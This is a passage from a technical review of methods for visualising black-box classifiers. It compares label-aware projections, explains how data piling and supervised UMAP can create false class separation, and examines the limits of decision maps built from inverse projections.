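Surrogate accuracy gives a less uniform picture. The score here is macro-F1, measured against the black box's predictions instead of the true labels. With a logistic regression as the surrogate, ILLUME did better with the outputs than without them in 25 combinations, worse in seven and the same in four. The average gain was about 0.03, and nearly half of the total came from a single dataset, churn, which concerns customers who leave a company. The churn scores for LightGBM show the value of combining outputs with a flexible encoder:

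| Encoder | Without model outputs | With model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.623 | 0.637 |
| ILLUME | 0.650 | 0.875 |

The linear encoder barely improves because a logistic regression on a linear projection is still a weighted sum of the original features, and a better projection can only change the weights. ILLUME can combine features in other ways, but training it without the outputs does not favour the combinations that LightGBM uses.

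A decision tree depends less on the encoder because it can make several splits. On the same data, its score on ILLUME's coordinates rose from 0.738 without the classifier's outputs to 0.852 with them.

Using the outputs raised decision preservation on churn from 0.542 to only 0.610. If few customers leave, the low score may be largely due to class size, since even a plot that separates a rare class perfectly can score about 0.6.

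In the exceptions, the scores did not always move together. On the ecoli dataset with XGBoost, using the outputs lowered ILLUME's decision preservation slightly, from 0.726 to 0.721, but raised the logistic surrogate's score from 0.988 to a perfect 1.000. On the ionosphere dataset with LightGBM, using the outputs raised decision preservation from 0.586 to 0.631, but lowered the logistic surrogate's score from 0.934 to 0.886 and the tree's from 0.968 to 0.919. With XGBoost on ionosphere, all three scores fell.

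Chance may explain part of this. Piaggesi and colleagues report surrogate accuracies for the ionosphere dataset that change in steps of 1.4 percentage points, which implies a test set of about 71 inputs. With so small a test set, a few inputs could account for the differences.

### Neighbours in DeepView

Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on 300 photographs from CIFAR-10 and a 20-layer neural network. They used each photograph's five nearest points in the plot to predict which class the network had assigned it. With ordinary UMAP on the pixels, the predictions were right 18.3% of the time, not far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. With DeepView's distances, they were right 96.3% of the time.

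The network classified 91.7% of all CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so a plot that grouped images perfectly by true label would match the network's predictions only about 92% of the time. DeepView's higher score suggests that it placed some misclassified images with the class the network gave them, as a plot of the network's decisions should.

The comparison nevertheless favours DeepView. Its distances are computed partly from the network's outputs for the plotted photographs, and Schulz and colleagues used the same nearest-neighbour score to choose the balance between output and pixel distance. UMAP on pixels is also a weak baseline for colour photographs because, as they note, an ordinary projection may preserve differences in brightness instead of differences between objects. A stronger test would give supervised UMAP the network's predicted classes and compare it with DeepView on new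 photographs.

### PCovC against true labels

Results measured against true labels apply to a black-box classifier only to the extent that its predictions match those labels. Suppose nearest neighbours in a plot predict the true labels with an error of 16%, and a classifier has an error of 10% on the same inputs. Their predictions could then differ on 6% to 26% of the inputs, depending on how many errors they share.

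Jorgensen and colleagues tested PCovC, their mixture of PCA and a linear classifier, by training a logistic regression on its two-dimensional maps. The accuracies on held-out molecules in the sulphur data were as follows.

| Classification | PCA | LDA | PCovC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of sulphur bond | 87% | 85% | 89% |
| Part of an aromatic ring system or not | 48% | 73% | 77% |

The test set had only 52 molecules, so PCovC's lead over LDA is two molecules in each row, and its lead over PCA on bond type is one. Its lead over PCA on aromaticity is 15 molecules, which is much harder to attribute to chance. For oxidation state, PCA already allowed perfect classification, so using labels could not improve the result.

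The gain from labels was thus large only where the main variation in the data had little to do with the classification. A larger test is consistent with this. Jorgensen and colleagues used kernel versions of the three methods, which can capture nonlinear relationships, to separate metals from non-metals among 984 held-out inorganic materials. Accuracy was 65% for kernel PCA, 88% for kernel LDA and 90% for kernel PCovC.

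Only 36 of the 550 test molecules in the toxicity data were toxic, so accuracy hardly distinguishes a useful map from a useless one. The logistic regression on the PCA map called every molecule non-toxic and was right 93.5% of the time. A logistic regression on all 2,048 original features found 17 of the 36 toxic molecules, but its accuracy was only 94.9%. Jorgensen and colleagues therefore counted the errors of each kind, and found that predictions improved as PCovC put more weight on the classes, eventually surpassing those from the full set of features. Unsupervised UMAP and t-SNE, like PCA, failed to separate the toxic molecules from the rest.

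On the MNIST digits, however, unsupervised UMAP clearly beat PCovC. A logistic regression on all the pixels reaches 92% accuracy, so the digits are close to linearly separable in the original space, but two linear coordinates are too few to show ten classes. UMAP did better without labels because images of the same digit tend to be neighbours, and its nonlinearity mattered more here than PCovC's access to the classes.

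The two approaches can also be combined. Jorgensen and colleagues first used PCovC to reduce the digits to a moderate number of dimensions, then applied UMAP. This separated the digits more clearly than using PCA for the first step or applying UMAP directly to the pixels.

### Supervised UMAP against true labels

Zhang and colleagues compared eight ways of representing the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. They fitted each projection on 60,000 pictures, reduced the pictures to two dimensions and used nearest neighbours to classify 10,000 new ones.

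| Representation | Error on training pictures | Error on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels | 8.0% | 14.6% |
| Supervised UMAP | 1.8% | 16.2% |
| UMAP | 14.5% | 24.7% |
| Sliced inverse regression | 29.2% | 49.8% |
| t-SNE | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| Kernel PCA | 30.5% | 51.5% |
| PCA | 30.5% | 51.7% |
| Kernel sliced inverse regression | 47.0% | 76.2% |

Two coordinates from supervised UMAP were nearly as informative about a new picture's class as all 784 pixels. Using labels reduced UMAP's error by about a third, but sliced inverse regression, a linear method that uses labels, performed almost the same as PCA, a linear method that ignores them. As with the digits, two linear axes cannot show ten classes well.

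Only the errors on new pictures are a fair comparison. Even PCA, which uses no labels, has an error that rises from 30.5% on the training pictures to 51.7% on new ones. This is probably because each training picture counts among its own nearest neighbours, which lowers every method's error on the training pictures.

Jorgensen and colleagues, citing work on gene-expression data, say that labels do not significantly change UMAP's performance because UMAP already separates clusters. This may be true when each class forms its own cluster, but it is not true for the clothing pictures.

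A different method, sliced inverse regression, did best on simulated data. Zhang and colleagues generated inputs with 500 features, of which only ten affected a yes-or-no class through a weighted sum. They trained on 500 inputs, tested on another 500 and repeated this with 100 datasets for each of three feature distributions. When the features were independent and normally distributed, the average test error was 35.7% for sliced inverse regression, 44.7% for supervised UMAP, 49.0% for UMAP and 49.3% for PCA, compared with about 50% for guessing.

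Sliced inverse regression suits this problem because it is designed to estimate the kind of weighted sum that determines the class. Supervised UMAP still places new inputs by ordinary distance, which the 490 irrelevant features dominate. On the other two distributions, the two label-aware methods performed about equally well. Both had lower average errors than PCA and unsupervised UMAP on all three distributions.

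These results concern classes, but an analyst may want to give supervised UMAP the black box's probabilities instead. Tests with continuous targets suggest that this may work poorly. In every simulated setting that Zhang and colleagues report, supervised UMAP predicted the target of new inputs worse than unsupervised UMAP. Dividing the target into intervals made the difference smaller but did not eliminate it.

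The same happened on 39,644 news articles, where the target was the logarithm of each article's number of shares. The mean squared error on new articles was 1.07 for unsupervised UMAP, 1.09 for supervised UMAP with intervals and 1.30 for supervised UMAP with the continuous target. Sliced inverse regression reached 1.00 and its kernel version 0.98, so the target did contain information a projection could use.

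Black-box probabilities may be easier targets than these. The simulated targets include random noise, and the number of shares depends on many things besides the recorded features, whereas a typical classifier's output depends only on its inputs. An analyst can also run the model on many more inputs than the 500 Zhang and colleagues trained on in each simulation. Comparing supervised and unsupervised UMAP on held-out model outputs would show whether these advantages are enough.

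## Can using labels create separation that is not there?

A label-aware projection can separate the inputs used to fit it even when the labels have nothing to do with the features. A viewer who sees only the plot may mistake this chance separation for real structure. The risk is greatest when features outnumber inputs, as when a genetics study measures thousands of genes in a few dozen patients.

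### Data piling

Suppose 50 inputs have 1,000 features each, and a coin toss gives every input a class, yᵢ = 1 or yᵢ = −1. A direction w sends each class to a single value if

wᵀxᵢ = yᵢ for every input i.

These are 50 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns. Unless some inputs are combinations of others, the equations have infinitely many solutions, whatever the coin tosses were. Statisticians call the result data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) explains that two classes can pile up completely when the number of features is at least the number of inputs minus one, which is 49 here.

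Ahn and Marron (2010), in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, study the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two piles. It is proportional to

w = Σ⁻(m₁ − m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the class averages, Σ is the covariance matrix of all the inputs, and Σ⁻ is its pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. Ahn (2006), in *High Dimension, Low Sample Size Data Analysis*, proves that LDA gives the same direction when there are fewer features than the number of inputs minus one. With more features LDA's ratio breaks down, because the spread within the classes, its denominator, is zero along many directions. The maximal data piling direction is the one among them with the largest numerator.

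The gap between the piles can be very wide. If the features are independent with standard deviation 1 and each class has 25 inputs, the class averages differ by about 0.28 in each feature by chance alone. Over 1,000 features, this gives a distance between the averages of 0.28 × √1000, or about 8.9. Nearly all of that distance remains in the gap between the piles, which is about 8.7.

New inputs were not used to compute w, so their positions along it follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred close to the midpoint, whichever class the coin gives them. The two piles lie about 4.4 standard deviations from that centre, one on each side. The plot therefore shows two distant dots, with almost every new input in the empty space between them.

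Labels can also exaggerate a difference that exists. Ahn simulated 60 inputs with 4,000 features, where the true averages of the two classes were 0.1 and −0.1 in every feature. On the maximal data piling direction, the inputs in each class again fall on one point. These two points should be about 20 units apart, while new inputs should form two bell curves with centres about 8 units apart and a standard deviation of 1. The classes are easy to tell apart, but the plot shows a gap more than twice as wide as it should be and hides all the variation within each class.

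### False groups in biology and chemistry

Biologists who compare the shapes of bones often have more measurements than specimens. Many use between-group PCA, which applies PCA to the group averages and then projects the individual specimens onto the resulting axes. Unlike LDA, it runs with any number of features. In *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019) tested it on 120 simulated specimens in three groups of 40, all drawn from the same distribution. The groups should have overlapped, but they moved further apart as the number of features rose from 12 to 120 to 360.

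The averages of g groups differ in at most g − 1 dimensions, so the plot keeps all the differences between them, including those due to chance. The variation within groups extends over all p features, and the plot keeps only a small part of it. For independent features of equal variance and nᵢ specimens per group, Cardini and colleagues derive the expected share of the plotted variation that lies between groups:

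R² = p / (p + g(nᵢ − 1)).

For their three groups of 40, the formula gives 9% with 12 features, 51% with 120 and 75% with 360. In the full set of features, chance differences between the groups make up only about 1.7% of the variation, however many features there are. Simulations agree closely with the formula. With 80 features and ten specimens per group, it predicts 74.8%, and 10,000 simulated datasets averaged 74.7%.

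Real measurements are usually correlated, so the variation within groups occupies fewer dimensions and the effect is weaker. Cardini and colleagues repeated the experiment with correlations taken from marmot jaws and vervet monkey skulls. Capturing 90% of the variance takes 10 principal components for the jaws and 56 for the skulls. The jaws produced less false separation, but it grew with the number of features in both cases. In a companion paper from 2019, Bookstein divided 30 simulated cases, each with 300 variables, into three arbitrary groups of ten. If the variables are independent, the formula predicts that 92% of the plotted variation will be between those groups.

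Chemists and researchers who study genes or metabolites often use partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) instead. Its first axis is the direction along which the inputs have the largest covariance with the labels. For centred inputs X and labels y, this direction is Xᵀy, which for two classes runs from one class average to the other. Between-group PCA and the dependence-maximising PCA described earlier use the same direction, so all three methods share the problem.

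In *So you think you can PLS-DA?* (2020), Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues generated random points, labelled them at random, and increased the number of features relative to the number of points. They then estimated the first component's error by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the method to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

| Points to features | Cross-validated error |
|---|---|
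| 2 to 1 | 53% |
| 1 to 2 | 53% |
| 1 to 20 | 50% |
| 1 to 200 | 48% |

The two groups looked more separate at each step, and with at least twice as many features as points, PLS-DA easily found a surface that divided them perfectly. The errors stayed at chance level throughout. However, when Ruiz-Perez and colleagues hid real clusters among noise features, PLS-DA found the relevant features much better than PCA did.

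### Supervised UMAP can separate classes even with few features

Having many inputs keeps linear methods from creating false separation. With 10,000 inputs, two features and random labels, no line through the data separates the classes. Supervised UMAP can create false separation even with many inputs, because it applies the labels directly to the edges of the neighbour graph.

Suppose each of those 10,000 inputs has 14 neighbours. About seven share its random label, and only about one input in 16,000 has no neighbour from its own class. Supervised UMAP almost removes the edges between classes, leaving two nearly separate graphs, one for each label. The layout will probably separate the two classes, even though they are thoroughly mixed in the original space.

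A new input has no label, and its nearest training inputs come from both classes about equally. It starts somewhere between the two clusters, and its final position gives no information about its class. An analyst can check how much separation the labels alone create in real data by shuffling them and running the program again.

### When the labels come from the model

A typical classifier never assigns classes at random, so if a plot of its outputs separates two classes, the model does distinguish them, though the plot may separate them along the wrong direction.

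For example, suppose a model with 1,000 independent standard normal features classifies by the sign of x₁ alone. An analyst runs it on 50 inputs and projects them onto the line through the averages of the two predicted classes. Those averages differ by 1.6 in x₁, but the chance differences in the other 999 features combine to a distance of 8.9. The plot separates the 50 inputs perfectly, yet a new input lands on the side of its predicted class only about 56% of the time. That rises to about 88% if the analyst uses 10,000 inputs and 96% with 100,000.

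Even when the direction is right, the size of a gap can mislead. Data piling puts an input with a probability of 0.51 on the same point as one with a probability of 0.99. Supervised UMAP penalises all edges between predicted classes equally, so it can open a gap where the model is least certain. A viewer might then conclude that the model had no borderline cases. The distance from a point to the edge of its cluster is also a poor measure of the model's confidence.

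The arrangement of clusters is partly arbitrary too. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rashomon Effect for Visualizing High-Dimensional Data*, point out that many embeddings can preserve the same neighbourhoods about equally well while their clusters shift, rotate or stretch. In one demonstration, they arranged pictures of clothing from head to toe by adding a term that rewards a chosen order of classes along the horizontal axis. A viewer who didn't know about the added term could think the order came from the data. The researchers suggest comparing many good embeddings and trusting the pairs of neighbours that stay together across them.

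### New inputs and shuffled labels

The simplest check is to fit the projection on some inputs and plot others. For a black box, the analyst runs the model on the new inputs and sees whether they land among inputs used for the fit that have the same predicted class. In the example with 50 inputs, this would reveal the 56% agreement.

Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. Cardini and colleagues recommend comparing cross-validated accuracy with chance, and testing for group differences in the full set of features instead of on the plot. In *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, Cardini and Polly (2020) consider drawing the plot from cross-validated positions, so that each specimen is placed on axes computed without it.

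A permutation test asks whether the separation exceeds what random labels would produce. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, describe a version for projections:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the labels and project the inputs onto its direction.
2. Measure the separation, for example by the difference between the class averages.
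3. Shuffle the labels, fit a new direction and measure again, many times over.
4. Count the separation as significant at the 5% level if it is among the largest 5% of the shuffled results.

The new fit in step 3 is essential. If the analyst shuffled the labels but kept the old direction, the shuffled groups would overlap, and almost any original separation would look large by comparison. Wei and colleagues drew two samples of 50 from the same distribution with 1,000 features, and a classifier's direction separated them very well. Directions refitted to shuffled labels separated the shuffled groups about as well, so the test correctly found no evidence of a difference. *diproperm* (2020) describes software that plots the shuffled results with the smallest and largest separation next to the original, so viewers can see how distinct random groups can look.

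The choice of measure affects what the test detects. In another example from Wei and colleagues, the two samples had equal averages but differently shaped distributions. The test did not reject equality when it used the difference between averages, but it did when it used the t-statistic, which also accounts for spread. A significant result therefore doesn't always mean that the classes have different centres.

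For model outputs, a permutation test can fail to detect a dependence that certainly exists. In the example where the model uses only x₁, the class averages of the 50 inputs are about 9.1 apart, and shuffled labels give 8.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the test would usually miss this dependence. Such a result means that the projection has not found the model's rule, and the analyst should run the model on more inputs.

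Piling alone does not prove overfitting. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) describes settings with far more features than inputs in which another direction also piles up independent test data. Only new inputs can show whether piling holds beyond the training data.

### Do random forests avoid exaggerated separation?

*Supervised Visualization for Data Exploration* (Rhodes, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) argues that many label-aware methods exaggerate the separation between classes because they put the labels directly into their objective. The paper's alternative, RF-PHATE, takes its similarities from a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random sample of the inputs, drawn with replacement, and the inputs left out are "out of bag" for that tree.

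The proximity of two inputs is the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf (the end of a branch). Rhodes and colleagues define it for out-of-bag inputs. Trees mostly split on features that help to predict the class, so two inputs can have a high proximity even if they differ greatly in irrelevant features. Two inputs of the same class have a low proximity if they differ in relevant features.

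RF-PHATE turns each input's proximities into the probabilities of a random walk that is likely to step to similar inputs. It runs the walk for several steps to connect inputs that share no leaf. It then computes the differences between the logarithms of the resulting probabilities and places the points so that distances in the plot match those differences.

The out-of-bag rule gives some protection against false separation. It counts a pair of inputs only in trees that neither helped to train, so their labels cannot have influenced whether they share a leaf. If the labels are random, proximities within a class should then be no higher on average than those between classes. This protection is lost if a program also counts each tree's training inputs. Each leaf of a fully grown tree usually contains training inputs from only one class, so training inputs with different labels would rarely share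 a leaf.

Rhodes and colleagues tested RF-PHATE on the Iris dataset of 150 flowers after adding 1,000 noise features, and repeated the simulation ten times. Two of the three species overlap in the original measurements. RF-PHATE showed this overlap, but PLS-DA separated the two species, as expected with so many more features than flowers, and a supervised version of Isomap collapsed each species to a single point.

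The numerical results are less decisive. Rhodes and colleagues predicted the original measurements from each two-dimensional map. For petal length, the error was 0.330 with RF-PHATE and 0.348 with supervised Isomap, even though the Isomap plot had no visible structure within a species. Knowing the species is evidently enough to predict petal length quite well, so a collapsed map loses little on this score. The difference was larger for sepal length, where the error was 0.459 with RF-PHATE and 0.522 with supervised Isomap.

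Aumon, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Random Forest Autoencoders for Guided Representation Learning*, extend RF-PHATE so that a neural network can place new inputs. Their proximity of input i to training input j uses only the trees for which i is out of bag:

p(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (1/|Sᵢ|) Σₜ cⱼ(t) / |Mᵢ(t)|.

Here Sᵢ is the set of those trees, cⱼ(t) is the number of times the sample for tree t contains j, and Mᵢ(t) is the list of sampled inputs in i's leaf, with repeats. A tree contributes zero if j is in another leaf. For example, suppose Sᵢ has two trees. In the first, i's leaf has four sampled inputs, two of which are copies of j, so that tree contributes 0.5. In the second, j is in another leaf, so the average is 0.25.

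The network compresses each input's list of proximities to two coordinates and learns to reconstruct the list from them, while a second training term keeps the coordinates close to those of RF-PHATE. Aumon and colleagues tested it on held-out inputs from 20 datasets, measuring how well nearest neighbours in the plot predicted the true class and whether the plot relied on the features that matter for classification. For the second, they ranked the features by how much classification accuracy fell when they scrambled each one. They then ranked them again by how much the agreement between original and plotted distances fell when they replaced each one with noise. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1.

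| Method | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Agreement between feature rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest autoencoder | 0.831 | 0.776 |
| Centroid-encoder | 0.797 | 0.765 |
| Supervised UMAP (neural network version) | 0.797 | 0.647 |
| RF-PHATE | 0.794 | 0.749 |
| UMAP (neural network version) | 0.655 | 0.674 |
| PLS-DA | 0.592 | 0.659 |
| PCA | 0.563 | 0.733 |

Supervised UMAP separated the classes of new inputs much better than PCA did, but its overall arrangement reflected the relevant features less well. Aumon and colleagues attribute this to too much emphasis on class separation. The labels may not be the main cause, however, because UMAP without labels also scored below PCA. The centroid-encoder, which doesn't use a forest, matched supervised UMAP's accuracy and came close to the forest autoencoder in how well its overall arrangement reflected the relevant features.

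These results support the claim that forest methods keep relevant structure, but they don't measure whether the gaps are too wide. Aumon and colleagues themselves criticise RF-PHATE's standard way of placing new inputs, which squeezed the clusters in their plot of hand signs and hid variation within them. Shuffling the labels would test the claim more directly.

An analyst can also train the forest on a black box's predictions. The map then shows the features the forest relies on, which may differ from those the black box uses if several features predict its output equally well.

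### Why class separation is a poor score

Researchers often rate a projection by how well it separates the classes. One common measure, the silhouette score, compares a point's average distance a to its own class with its average distance b to the nearest other class:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The data piling plot of 50 inputs with random labels gets a perfect score of 1, because a is zero for every point. A projection that correctly showed the two classes mixed together would score close to zero.

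When a dataset's classes overlap, a good projection should show the overlap. Jeon and colleagues addressed this problem in *Classes are not Clusters* (2023) with a measure called Label Trustworthiness and Continuity. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller explain in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) that this measure rewards separation in the plot only when the classes are also separate in the original space. They object that it still compares the centres of the classes, which works badly when one class surrounds another.

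Their own index compares angles. Take a point i from one class and two points j and k from another, and let θ be the angle at i between the lines to j and k. The index is the average of

(cos θ_X − cos θ_Y)²

over such triplets, where θ_X is the angle in the original space and θ_Y the angle in the plot. Lower values are better, and zero means that every class looks the same from every other class as it did before the projection. The full calculation grows with the cube of the number of points, so Gunaratne and colleagues sample 40 triplets per point.

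The angular index is illustrated with points on five nested spheres. A UMAP plot that turned the spheres into separate blobs had the best silhouette score. A random projection scored best on Label Trustworthiness and Continuity, because all five spheres have the same centre. A plot that kept more of the nested arrangement scored best on the angular index, but this was expected because the method that produced it was trained to minimise that index.

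The angular index doesn't solve the problem of random labels. With 1,000 independent features, any three points form a nearly equilateral triangle, so θ_X is about 60 degrees and its cosine is 0.5. In the data piling plot, j and k coincide, so θ_Y is zero and its cosine is 1, which gives an index of 0.25. A random two-dimensional projection, which correctly mixes the classes, gives about 0.41. Lower values are better, so the false separation gets the better score. Gunaratne and colleagues warn that the index becomes uninterpretable when the classes are unrelated to the data. An analyst therefore needs to use new inputs or shuffled labels to establish that the classes differ before using the index to judge how a plot arranges them.

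## Can a two-dimensional map show where the decision boundary lies?

An embedding shows the classifier's decisions only at the plotted inputs. If a cluster of predicted cats is separated from a cluster of predicted dogs, the decision boundary runs somewhere between them, but the white space doesn't show where. *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues, 2019) presents decision maps as a way to address this sparsity. A decision map fills the white space with colour, so a boundary appears as a line between two colours.

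### From pixels back to inputs

Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, describe the steps that the main methods share:

1. Project a dataset, usually the classifier's training inputs, to the plane.
2. Lay a grid of pixels over the area that the points cover.
3. Reconstruct a full input for each pixel with an inverse projection.
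4. Run the classifier on every reconstructed input.
5. Colour each pixel by the predicted class, often with darker shades where the classifier is less confident.

A map of 500 by 500 pixels takes 250,000 runs of the classifier, however many features the inputs have. A grid over all the features would need far more.

The saving comes from step 3, which is also the weak point. A projection can send different inputs to the same place, so it usually has no exact inverse, and most pixels have no data point on them at all. Developers typically fit the inverse projection P⁻¹ to the data points, where they know the right answer, by minimising the average of

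‖P⁻¹(P(x)) − x‖²,

and then apply it to all the other pixels, where they have nothing to check it against.

PCA has the simplest inverse. A pixel at (z₁, z₂) becomes the input m + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂, where m is the average input and u₁ and u₂ are the first two principal directions. Every component that PCA discarded gets its average value. Suppose inputs have three independent features, normally distributed around zero with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 1. A model puts an input in class A when x₃ is above 0.5 and in class B otherwise. PCA keeps x₁ and x₂, so every pixel becomes an input with x₃ = 0, and the whole map has the colour of class B. Each colour is correct for the input behind it, but the map shows no boundary even though the model puts 31% of the data in class A.

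### Three ways to build the map

The 2019 design, called the decision boundary map (DBM), works with any projection but usually uses UMAP or t-SNE, which ignore labels. iLAMP, an early inverse projection for DBM, interpolated between nearby data points. It was so slow that the developers divided the map into cells larger than a pixel, reconstructed a few inputs per cell and coloured each cell by majority vote, which left jagged borders. Later versions train a neural network to reconstruct each original input from its two coordinates.

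Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues (2022) argue in *SDBM* that outliers in an unsupervised projection can produce small islands of colour that make the map hard to read. To make their supervised decision boundary map (SDBM), they train a single network with an encoder that reduces each input to two coordinates and a decoder that rebuilds the input from them. An extra term in the loss penalises errors in predicting the input's class.

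The classes in that term are the dataset's true labels. The classifier under study affects only the colours, not the positions of the points. This can hide mistakes. SDBM's training tends to place the husky in the snow, which the model calls a wolf, among the other huskies. The pixel there may decode to something like an ordinary husky, which the model classifies correctly, so the background would have the colour for "husky". An analyst who wants the positions to depend on the model could train the network on predicted classes instead.

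DeepView does use the model's outputs to place the points, through the distances described earlier. To reconstruct an input for a pixel on the map, it runs UMAP in reverse, looking for an input whose closeness to the known inputs matches the pixel's closeness to their points.

### Did the label-aware maps win?

Wang, Machado and Telea compared all three designs, using UMAP and a neural network for DBM. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network on 5,000 inputs from each of four datasets and kept the rest for testing. DeepView failed to run with the support vector machine, which left 44 maps.

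Two of their measures use only the data points. Map accuracy is the share of points whose pixel has the colour of their true label. Data consistency is the share whose pixel has the colour of the class the model gives to the original input, so it is the only one of the two that measures fidelity to the model.

The other two main measures cover every pixel. Map consistency takes the input corresponding to a pixel, projects it, reconstructs an input from the new position and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. Class stability repeats this round trip up to ten times and records how many trips the class lasts.

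High scores on these pixel measures don't guarantee a useful map. The one-colour PCA map scores 100% on both, because every round trip returns to its starting point. But its data consistency is only 69%, because all the class A points lie on class B pixels.

The rankings differed from one dataset to the next.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone sensor data on human activities | 561 | 6 | SDBM and DeepView, about equal |
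| MNIST digits | 784 | 10 | DBM |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 784 | 10 | SDBM |
| Reuters news reports | 5,000 | 6 | DeepView |

DBM did best on the digits in every respect, without using labels. This fits the earlier finding that unsupervised UMAP separates digits well. DBM failed on the news reports, where each feature reflects the use of a word, but both label-aware designs performed adequately. On the clothing, DeepView's scores were close to SDBM's at the data points but much lower across the map's pixels. Its scores also fell more than the others' from training data to test data.

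We can't tell from the comparison how much of this is due to the labels, because the methods also differ in other ways. SDBM uses a different type of projection from DBM and trains the projection and its inverse together, while DeepView has its own inverse projection as well as its own distances. Training SDBM with and without its label term would be a cleaner test.

The designs differed more clearly in speed. SDBM took less than ten seconds on average to fit its projections to synthetic data with up to 5,000 inputs and 500 features. At the largest size, DeepView with a support vector machine took more than 2.7 hours, and it could not draw maps larger than 150 by 150 pixels.

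Maps can also agree at the data points but differ in the space between those points. On five well-separated synthetic clusters, DBM, DeepView and SDBM all scored 100% on the data-point measures for test inputs. But class stability was 0.99 for DBM and DeepView and only 0.80 for SDBM (Wang, 2025, *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models*).

### A thin slice of the input space

The main objection to decision maps is that they don't cover every possible input. In a small experiment with three features, Wang, Machado and Telea plotted the reconstructed inputs in the original space. For all three designs, these inputs formed a surface that ran through the clusters of data, and the map showed nothing about the model away from that surface.

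In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea (2024) tested whether this also holds with more features. To estimate how many dimensions a set of inputs locally fills, they took each input's 120 nearest neighbours, applied PCA and counted the components needed to keep more than 95% of the variance. A flat sheet scores 2, even in a space of 784 features. The table compares the original inputs with those each method reconstructed from their positions on the plane.

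| Inputs | Clusters, 10 features | Clusters, 30 features | Clusters, 100 features | Human activities | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.67 | 26.05 | 66.13 | 54.01 | 53.33 |
| DBM | 2.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.94 | 3.85 |
| SDBM | 2.07 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| DeepView | 3.74 | 3.58 | 3.67 | 6.85 | 6.02 |

The dimensionality estimates are rough. The clusters with 100 features fill all 100 dimensions, but the method estimates only 66. For MNIST it estimates 53, while earlier studies estimated between 13 and 33. Even so, the dimensionality of every reconstruction is well below the lowest of these figures.

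Wang and Telea then made the same estimate for the inputs that correspond to all 250,000 pixels of a map. For DBM and SDBM, the estimate was exactly 2 almost everywhere. For DeepView, it averaged 2.20 and reached 9 near some data points, but when the researchers enlarged two of these areas and filled them with more pixels, it was again very close to 2. DeepView therefore also produces a surface, though a more crumpled one than DBM and SDBM do.

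The result was arguably inevitable, because a smooth function of two coordinates can only trace out a surface. Wang and Telea argue that it still needed measuring, because some known functions fill a higher-dimensional space from a lower-dimensional one. Such a function would help very little for a map made of pixels, because an even grid of 250,000 inputs over ten features would have fewer than four points per axis.

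The line on a decision map is where the surface cuts through the model's decision boundary. The map shows only this curve, however many dimensions the full boundary has.

### What islands and smooth borders mean

The shape of the curve depends on the surface as well as on the model. Take the model that chooses class A when x₃ is above 0.5. Its boundary is a flat plane, with one region on each side. The PCA surface x₃ = 0 lies entirely in class B and gives a map of one colour. A tilted surface, x₃ = 0.5 + 0.1x₁, gives two colours with a straight border. On a gently rippled surface,

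x₃ = 0.5 + 0.1 sin x₁,

the colours alternate, and between x₁ = −20 and x₁ = 20 the map has 14 stripes. No pixel on it represents an input more than 0.1 from the boundary. All three maps colour their pixels correctly, and all three describe the same model.

Several islands of one colour can therefore belong to a single region that connects somewhere off the surface. The surface can also miss a region that really is separate. Wang and Telea found an example in three measurements of 100 flowers from the Iris dataset. With only three features, they could run six classifiers on a grid of 150 points per axis and draw the true regions. A decision tree split one class into two separate regions, but only DBM's map showed both.

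The maps captured the general character of the boundaries, showing that logistic regression, the support vector machine and the neural network had smoother boundaries than the other three classifiers. But the mapping method also affects how the boundaries look. In the 2023 comparison, SDBM's regions were star-shaped with smooth borders, DeepView's were rounded blobs with breaks in their borders, and DBM's were irregular. A smooth border on an SDBM map is therefore weak evidence that the model's boundary is smooth.

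The two researchers extended the test to six inverse projections in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*. Logistic regression has a flat boundary by construction, but its maps from DeepView and iLAMP showed complicated, broken borders. These two methods also produced the most crumpled surfaces of the six. The researchers advise against using either method for decision maps because a small change in the model can greatly change the map when the surface is crumpled. Smoother surfaces, however, generally approximate the data points less well.

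The surface also affects comparisons between models. DBM and SDBM use the same surface for every classifier fitted to the same data, so any difference between their maps comes from the classifiers. DeepView builds a new surface for each model, so a difference between its maps may come from the classifiers or the surfaces.

An analyst can check an island by looking for data points on it, but some islands in the 2023 comparison had none. In several empty areas of the DBM maps, the reconstructed inputs lay close to the model's true boundary even at the centre of a region, where a viewer would expect the decision to be most secure. One empty area of the human-activity map also represented inputs far from all the training data, so the colours there show how the model treats inputs it may never receive.

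### Moving the slice

In *LCIP*, Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) accept that a map shows a surface and let the user move that surface. Their method, loss-controlled inverse projection, starts from any ordinary projection. An encoder summarises what the projection lost about each input in a code of 16 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the two coordinates and the code. A third network is trained to predict the coordinates from the code, while the encoder is trained to prevent this, so the code should contain only information that the position lacks.

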